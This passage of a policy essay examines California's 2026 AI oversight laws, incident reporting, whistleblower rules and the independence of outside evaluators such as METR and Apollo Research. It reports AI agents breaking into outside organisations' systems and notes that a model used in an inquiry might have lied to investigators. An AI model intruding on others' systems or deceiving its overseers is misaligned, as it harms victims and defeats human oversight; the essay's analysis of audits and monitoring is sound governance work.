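European experience suggests that unclear definitions lead to missing reports. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. According to Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian Medicare breach. The institute thinks this may be partly because the scope of the duty is uncertain.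 That explanation doesn't require bad faith, and it applies to California too, where a company unsure whether an incident counts has little reason to report it.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed SB 53 because it would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". The break-ins of 2026 have made the risks much harder to dismiss as hypothetical. But the association was right about the law's focus, because legislators set the reporting threshold at catastrophe and most of the harms that occurred fell below it.

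In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to lower that threshold. The company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, according to Fortune (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that it now wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI could be motivated by both safety and competition, but the proposal has merit either way because it would bring the Hugging Face break-in much closer to being covered by the law. It might still not cover Google's three intrusions if Gemini stopped before reaching anything confidential.

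In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues judged SB 53 partly as a way of producing evidence. They argue that governments risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by generating information for later laws to use. By that standard, its first year was disappointing. The most useful facts about the 2026 incidents came from Hugging Face, company announcements, journalists and the Australian government, and it is hard to find any that became public because SB 53 required disclosure.

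The law's effect on safety frameworks is easier to defend, because each large developer must now have one and can be penalised for ignoring it. But the Carnegie report still treated the amount of detail in a framework as an open question more than a year after Newsom signed the law. An earlier review, Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), rated SB 53 on a four-level scale against ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. That rating applies to the wording of the law, and a company could publish a much better framework than the law requires.

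### The Midas Project's complaint

A dispute over OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, was the clearest test of how specific these documents are. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. If a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, the framework requires special safeguards meant to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. OpenAI had treated the new model as high risk but, according to the Midas Project, did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

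OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework (Fortune, 2026). The company said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out long tasks independently. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report.

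OpenAI's reading may well be what its staff originally meant. A model that can hack but can't act for long without a person is arguably less likely to go rogue, so the combined test makes some sense. But to hold the company to its framework, people must be able to tell from the document what the company promised. If the company can settle an ambiguity when it releases a model, it can choose the reading under which the model passes. SB 53 requires developers to justify a material change to a framework within 30 days, but a developer that calls its new wording a clarification may not think it has changed anything.

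The dispute also shows that SB 53 makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one, which gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. Suppose one developer promises to have an outside team test every high-risk model for two weeks before release, while another promises "appropriate" testing. If both test for three days, the first has clearly broken its framework and the second probably hasn't. A minimum standard for what frameworks must contain would reduce this problem, because developers could no longer avoid commitments by writing loosely.

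No ruling or settlement on the complaint appears to be public. Under SB 53 only the attorney general can sue a developer for a violation, so the Midas Project could publish its allegations but not sue over them. Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism would have given it the right to sue.

The allegation arose only because someone compared the framework with the safety report and found a possible mismatch. Both documents were available to everyone, including the state. Reading technical documents that closely can take days, and the reader has to know enough to notice when a safeguard is missing. Few people do this work, and they will soon have more documents to read from three states.

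Scorecards save people from reading some of the companies' documents themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts gives companies letter grades based on public documents and survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade in the December 2025 edition, a C+. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the averages are not fully comparable because the researchers changed some indicators and added companies.

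Both editions came out before SB 53 took effect, so they are useful as a baseline but not as a test of the law. A scorecard can embarrass a company that publishes less than its rivals, but it is less useful for finding broken promises, which takes the kind of close comparison the Midas Project made.

### Who can safely speak up

Employees can reveal what the published documents leave out, such as the warning signs that OpenAI staff saw before the Hugging Face break-in. SB 53 is meant to protect employees who talk to the state, but it covers only some of them.

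SB 53's whistleblower protection applies to "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The statute does not list journalists. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

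The protection is fairly strong for those it covers. An employee who sues need only show that whistleblowing more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much harder standard, that it would have done the same anyway. Courts can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues and can make it pay a successful employee's legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the whistleblower every month and report to their directors at least every quarter.

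In July 2025, California Assembly committee staff described the bill as protecting both employees and contractors of large developers, but the version that passed in September left contractors out. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the definition excludes contractors, consultants, outside auditors and any employee whose job doesn't directly involve the risk of critical safety incidents. She also criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages, and expects the many qualifications to make lawsuits long and expensive. An engineer who is unsure whether the law covers them may reasonably keep quiet, even if a court would eventually have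 ruled that it did.

This criticism needs qualifying, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, in place for employees outside the narrow definition, and specifically mentions those who report violations of the new rules. Ignoring a safety framework is itself a violation, so an ordinary engineer who saw that happen would have some protection. The larger gap is for dangers that break no rule. SB 53 lets covered employees report those, but other employees would have to rely on the general law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

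The governor's expert working group wanted the law to also protect reports of conduct that isn't strictly illegal, and to require only good faith from the person reporting. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a specialist group, praised both ideas but thought the working group's recommendations still fell short of international standards. The final law requires only good faith to use the anonymous internal channel, but protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause, a stricter test. An employee who is sincere but has little evidence is therefore safer complaining to the company than to the state.

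### The November 2026 proposals

In a September 2026 executive order, Newsom asked state agencies how to widen the reporting rules to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The results came out on November 18. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names the four experts who advised on them: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

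The panel recommends that companies report more kinds of incident, and that they report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. It also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which no outsider can currently measure. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes these recommendations, along with the panel's more ambitious ideas on auditors and emergency shutdowns. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7.

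The Medicare case illustrates what the shorter deadline could change. OpenAI discovered that intrusion on August 11, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on August 26, Illinois's 72-hour deadline on August 14 and the proposed 48-hour deadline on August 13. OpenAI took until September 10. A report written in two days would certainly contain more mistakes than one written in a month, but that seems acceptable, since SB 53 already lets developers amend a report when they learn more.

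But the shorter deadline would achieve little without the wider definition. The Medicare breach almost certainly isn't a critical safety incident under the current law, so a 48-hour deadline wouldn't have required OpenAI to report it to California. Widening the definition would also create more work for the Office of Emergency Services. If it includes every time an agent reaches a website it shouldn't, the office could receive thousands of trivial reports and miss serious ones. A rule covering any unauthorised entry into an outside organisation's systems would be easier to apply and would include most of the publicly known 2026 cases.

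Extending whistleblower protection to contractors would matter most for outside testing. Irregular knew about Google's break-ins weeks before the public did, but SB 53 does not protect a worker at such a firm who tells the attorney general. The proposed change might protect that worker, although legislators would have to specify that "contractors" includes a contracting company's staff, not only individuals the developer hires directly. They would also have to widen what a whistleblower may report. Google considered its break-ins harmless, and a contractor who disagreed could have struggled to show a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

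## What makes an outside evaluator independent

An outside evaluator is not necessarily an independent one. Irregular, for example, reported Gemini's break-ins to Google, its client, and not to the public.

An evaluator can depend on a developer in four ways. The developer may choose the evaluator, which lets it pick a lenient one and replace a strict one. It may pay the evaluator. It may decide which models, records and staff the evaluator has access to. And it may control what the evaluator publishes, so an evaluator that finds a serious problem may be unable to make it public.

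An evaluator can decline a developer's money and still depend on the developer for access. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no compensation for evaluating companies' models, but it has accepted access and tokens (the units of text developers use to meter model use) from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. By contrast, a firm that audits a listed company's accounts charges the company a fee but has a legal right to see its books.

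### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an evaluator comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The scheme's safeguards look sensible on paper. The regulator recertifies auditors every two years, no firm may audit a plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate.

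But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). That was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them.

The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year experiment with all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. They picked half the plants in each region at random and changed four things for them:

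- The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, fixed in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of such a back-check was 20%.
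- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how accurate the back-checks showed its readings to be.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the same agencies to a random sample of these plants to compare the auditors' reports with actual conditions.

At the plants that hired their own auditors, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new rules, the rate was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired it, so the improvement did not come simply from bringing in more honest auditors.

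The plants also polluted less under the new rules. About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers surveyed every plant and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

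Because the researchers introduced the four changes together, the experiment can't separate the effect of each. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debt, and here, by contrast, the borrower still usually chooses and pays the agency. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and one by investors. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its team closer to the business side.

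Neither study is as strong as a randomised experiment, and investors have interests of their own. But the findings are consistent with the evidence from Gujarat's auditors. The reforms to credit ratings were much milder than Gujarat's. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to collect their fees upfront. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold payment for an unwelcome rating, but the issuer can still go to another agency next time.

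### When honesty pays

An auditor that cares only about money compares two costs. A false report costs it something if someone finds out, and an honest but unwelcome report costs it something if the client leaves. It will report honestly when:

*chance of detection × loss if caught > chance of losing the client × future fees*

Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year and will stay for five more years if it gets a favourable report, so the future fees are worth $10 million. An honest report would be unfavourable and carry a 50% chance of losing the client, for an average cost of $5 million. A dishonest report would carry a 5% chance of being exposed and losing $30 million in other business, for an average cost of $1.5 million. Lying costs the auditor less, so it lies. The table varies these invented figures.

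| Arrangement | Average cost of lying | Average cost of honesty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the auditor; 5% chance of detection | $1.5 million | $5 million | Lying |
| Developer chooses; good back-checks raise detection to 20% | $6 million | $5 million | Honesty, narrowly |
| Developer chooses; weaker back-checks raise detection to 10% | $3 million | $5 million | Lying |
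| A public body assigns the auditor; 5% chance of detection and 5% chance that the developer gets it removed | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | Honesty |

Assigning an auditor to the developer works here even though false reports are hard to detect, because the developer can no longer punish the auditor by switching to another one. This matters for AI, where a false report may be very hard to catch.

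Assignment alone would create a new problem, since an auditor whom the client can't dismiss could demand money for a good report. In Gujarat, the fixed fee prevented open bargaining, and the back-checks made secret deals riskier. Even with assignment, if the auditor's staff hope to work for the developer one day, an honest report could still hurt their chances.

### What carries over to AI

The same pollution auditing firm reported differently depending on who hired and paid it. This finding carries over best to AI, and it probably applies to a consultancy that sells safety reviews to an AI company.

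Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI. A second team can measure the same pollutant at the same chimney two weeks later and expect a similar number. There is no equivalent number for whether a model is safe, and two competent teams can disagree because they tested it in different ways. A second team could rerun the first team's test on the same version of the model, which would catch invented results but not a test that was too easy.

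Random assignment also needs a large enough pool of evaluators, and frontier AI has only a handful. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the field as a few small groups, mostly nonprofits, with no settled way of paying for the work. A developer would therefore get the same evaluators repeatedly, however they were assigned.

The biggest difference is that Gujarat already had rules on access and publication. The state could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, and the auditor's report went to the regulator as well as to the plant. The experiment kept those rules but changed who chose and paid the auditor, and added back-checks and pay linked to accuracy. METR has no fees to protect, so a central fund would not make it much more independent. But it does need developers to give it access, so future access replaces future fees in the calculation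 above.

A law requiring developers to give access to evaluators they hadn't chosen would make outside evaluation more independent. California's SB 813, which the legislature passed in August 2026, concerns who may act as a verifier, and in November the governor's expert panel recommended mandatory independent audits, as CalMatters reported.

### How much an auditor needs to see

An auditor that has seen very little is not much use, even if it is completely free to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an audit deserves. In the table, API access means sending requests to a model through the interface that outside software uses. Grey-box access gives a partial view of a model's inner workings, and white-box access gives a full view.

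| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | API access to several versions of a model, plus some non-public information about that system | Some honest mistakes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, extensive internal documents, some continuous monitoring, interviews with staff in several roles | More mistakes, including in company practices, but probably not deliberate deception |
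| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access, more monitoring, authority to examine any area of concern | Subtler errors and some deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, computing hardware and governance | Active attempts to deceive the auditor |

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

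The higher levels look at the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can give a misleading picture of the developer. Companies keep many models at once, including research models and versions for particular customers, so an auditor who checks only the best-known product may miss a more dangerous one. According to OpenAI, the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that it did not intend to release, so even a sound audit of its public products could have missed it.

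The levels measure confidence, which is not quite the same as independence, because a developer could give generous access to an auditor it had picked for being friendly. The paper therefore also recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate models, helped write the paper. Their organisations could gain from more auditing, but the staff also know better than most people what developers refuse to show.

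### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident is the most detailed case of an outside group investigating a frontier developer at the developer's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms unusually openly. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt joined them from Redwood Research.

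OpenAI and the investigators agreed on July 29 on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry would cover and added one of the questions, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. Everything else was out of scope, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. So the investigators could not judge whether staff should have stopped the evaluation after the June 27 alert, which a regulator would probably have asked first.

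The original plan allowed two days on site. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all, after they pointed out gaps in the data. They started with about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, and ended with about 1,300. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, or take data directly from OpenAI's systems.

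OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the extra visits, which substantially changed the report, but it was free to refuse them. The investigators also tested whether the records were complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the records of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that they had records for nearly all the relevant agents. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the records, so this check, though sensible, would not have found anything missing from both.

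METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth in six days. The credits were not income, and METR used them only for the inquiry. But its team of three could not have read the material in that time without AI help, so OpenAI could have ended the inquiry by withdrawing the credits.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, and about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had lied to them. They had more direct evidence that it often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading, which was a less sinister problem. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that Greenblatt called the effort a "slop-vestigation", and pointed out that the tool, the subject and the funder all came from one company. Using a rival's model would have meant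 sending OpenAI's confidential records to that rival. A freely downloadable model running on OpenAI's computers might have avoided both problems, but would probably have been less capable.

OpenAI also had considerable power over publication. The investigators could describe the scope and general terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. Their private report included over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made important redactions that the text did not explain, and they said it had not. That statement makes the redactions much less worrying. But the investigators also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and readers cannot learn from such a statement how much difference those changes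 made.

METR wrote in a footnote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They acknowledged that this concern influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. This pressure required no threat from OpenAI, and the investigators' motive was partly public-spirited.

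An outside evaluator can criticize a developer without losing access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected, among other things, that a staff survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other outside evaluator. One case can't establish that criticism carries no risk.

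The inquiry was also smaller than METR thought it should be. According to The Decoder, METR had said that a full investigation, including an examination of how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator who works inside a developer for months, with continuing access to its systems and staff, could go much further. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

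OpenAI had already tried a small version from July 21 to August 11, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers' devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The evaluators had deep access, but their publication terms were worse than METR's in the Hugging Face inquiry.

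Anthropic's first choice after its pledge was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems right because, although Faculty may do excellent work, an unfavourable report could put far more than its own fee at risk, which raises the potential loss from honesty in the calculation above.

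METR's agreement with Anthropic, announced on October 15, is much stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. This arrangement resembles AAL-2 but falls short of AAL-3, which would let the auditor examine any area of concern.

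Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, which also evaluates models; and Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings. The table lists each evaluator's assignments at the two companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes most of the OpenAI assignments.

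| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Access close to an employee's; no veto over findings |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Anthropic pays; early stage |
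| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six staff for four months; limited staff contacts |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Training runs and models' inner workings | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

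These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

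Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, and objected that OpenAI often also approves the members of the assessment teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to treat the article's tone with caution, but the evaluators' own announcements support much of what it reported about the terms.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily picked credible groups but argued that the company still had not kept Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. Such work can make models safer, but it is more a service to the developer than a check on it.

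Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's freedom to explain those limits is a very good feature of the agreement, because readers should at least learn when Apollo can't check something.

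The rules on talking to staff are much weaker. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm. OpenAI reasonably worries about rumours being published as findings, but an employee who thinks a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to speak if the company hears about the conversation first.

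OpenAI's staff already had reason to be cautious. In October, CNBC reported that the company had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right, but the fear could keep people quiet either way. METR's proposal for embedded evaluations, published that month, asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

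Even an evaluator with excellent terms can run out of time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examination, where large banks have teams of resident examiners. Six people can still find important problems, but they can't give much assurance about what they had no time to read. The comparison also fails because bank examiners work for a public authority and the bank can't decline to have them back.

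Anthropic and OpenAI can decide whether an outside evaluator stays. If Apollo's team began work when OpenAI announced the pilot, its four months will end in March 2027. The team plans to publish two reports, and OpenAI can then decide whether to invite it to stay.

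## Laws that license auditors or require audits

Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires AI developers such as OpenAI to have an outside auditor. California passed two laws that year on who may act as an auditor, but neither requires developers to hire one.

### Regulatory markets

California's approach resembles a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they suggested that governments set the outcomes they want from AI companies and license private regulators to achieve them. Each company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would supervise these regulators and could withdraw the licence of any that failed.

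Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and agencies lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. A private regulator could pay enough to hire specialists and would have a commercial reason to invent better and cheaper tests. Elected governments would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

The main objection is that developers are the private regulators' customers. A developer choosing between two licensed regulators may pick the more lenient one, and the stricter one must then relax its standards or lose business. The government is supposed to prevent this by judging private regulators on their results. That could work fairly well for common harms such as car crashes, but catastrophes are too rare to show which regulators are working. Suppose a strict regulator's customers have a 1% chance of causing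 a catastrophe each year, and a lenient regulator's customers have a 2% chance. After ten years, the strict regulator would have a 90% chance of a clean record and the lenient one an 82% chance. The government would need some other way to tell them apart, such as repeating a sample of their tests.

### SB 813 before it became law

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally made private oversight voluntary and offered legal protection as an incentive. California's attorney general would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis of the March 2025 text, certification would have been a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

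The defence would have protected both the developer of a certified model and the companies that used it. Committee staff gave the example of a company that puts certified self-driving software on the road despite noticing serious safety problems. If one of its cars killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could not hold either the company or the developer liable.

Committee staff also warned of a "race to the bottom" among certifiers competing for business. Immunity would have made that race worse. Suppose two certifiers each charge $1 million. The strict one requires $20 million of safety work, after which the model causes an average of $5 million in injuries. The lenient one requires only $5 million, after which the model causes an average of $30 million.

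| Share of injury costs the developer pays | Total cost with strict certifier | Total cost with lenient certifier | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $26 million | $36 million | Strict |
| One third | $22.7 million | $16 million | Lenient |
| None, because of immunity | $21 million | $6 million | Lenient |

A developer that is fully liable for the harm its models cause has a reason to want a strict certifier, and immunity removes that reason. Ordinary liability may also be too weak an incentive, because victims often can't recover everything they lose. Some won't know whose model harmed them. Hugging Face, for example, didn't know at first.

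The California Senate Judiciary Committee also reported that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers. Fathom thought it was one of only a handful of organisations with the necessary expertise. A coalition that included the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy doubted that anyone in the country, except perhaps Fathom, could qualify.

Fathom had a serious conflict of interest, because it was asking for a law under which it might decide, with very few competitors, whether a company's victims could sue it. Fathom's ambition doesn't prove that the bill was bad, since an organisation that wants to do a job may understand it well. But the bill's safeguards against such conflicts were weak, since each certifier would have audited its own independence and the attorney general could not have modified the certifier's plans.

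Business groups and consumer advocates both opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill's criteria were vague and that it excluded industry from the certifying bodies. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider a developer's compliance with good standards, so immunity would help only when the standards were poor.

McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless it found evidence to the contrary. This would protect developers much less than immunity, because people who sue for negligence generally have to prove carelessness anyway.

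The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators later dropped the presumption too. They also replaced the attorney general's role with a state commission. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the version the committee considered on July 1, which Fathom still sponsored. Under that version, a seven-member commission would have written a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for companies that wanted to show they did more. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI.

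### What California enacted

Some accounts of SB 813 describe versions that never became law. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a legislative tracking page, still includes the commission in its summary, but the enacted text below it does not. Reported votes differ because they were on different versions. The Senate passed an earlier version 31 to 7 and accepted the Assembly's final changes 37 to 0 on August 30, 2026. By then the bill had lost most of what people had objected to, and Newsom signed it on September 9.

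The enacted law gives the work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside assessors with demonstrated expertise in the risks of AI systems. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance over a conflict of interest. AI companies have some influence over the criteria, because the agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing companies as well as safety experts.

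An IVO may charge the developer market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This bars developers from explicitly paying for a favorable report, but an IVO may still worry about its next contract, as auditors in Gujarat did before the experiment.

The law gives an IVO no right to see a developer's models or records. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding, but the report need not include its findings about any developer.

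By the time the bill passed, a one-sentence rule about evidence had replaced immunity. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This is better than immunity because a court can ask how thorough the audit was, so a lenient one should carry less weight. But if the Consumer Attorneys were right that courts could already consider such evidence, developers have little new reason to volunteer for audits. An unfavorable audit could also help the person suing, which gives a developer with something to hide a reason not to commission one.

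### Registering auditors

California's other new law, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register with the state. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2029, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. That would probably include checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 safety framework, but it might not include Apollo Research's study of whether OpenAI's models scheme against their developer.

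A registered auditor cannot audit its own work or take on a client if another business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as a conflict. Faculty might have trouble meeting the independence rule for a covered audit of Anthropic, because its owner and Anthropic have a joint business group.

The rules on auditors changing jobs became weaker as the bill progressed. The version in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. It still requires people to wait 12 months before auditing anything they were responsible for at the company.

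The auditor must tell the company about every deficiency and any material gap in the access it received. Outsiders would find this very useful, but AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the company. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, proposes more openness. An independent evaluator would publish its own review, including whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims about risk.

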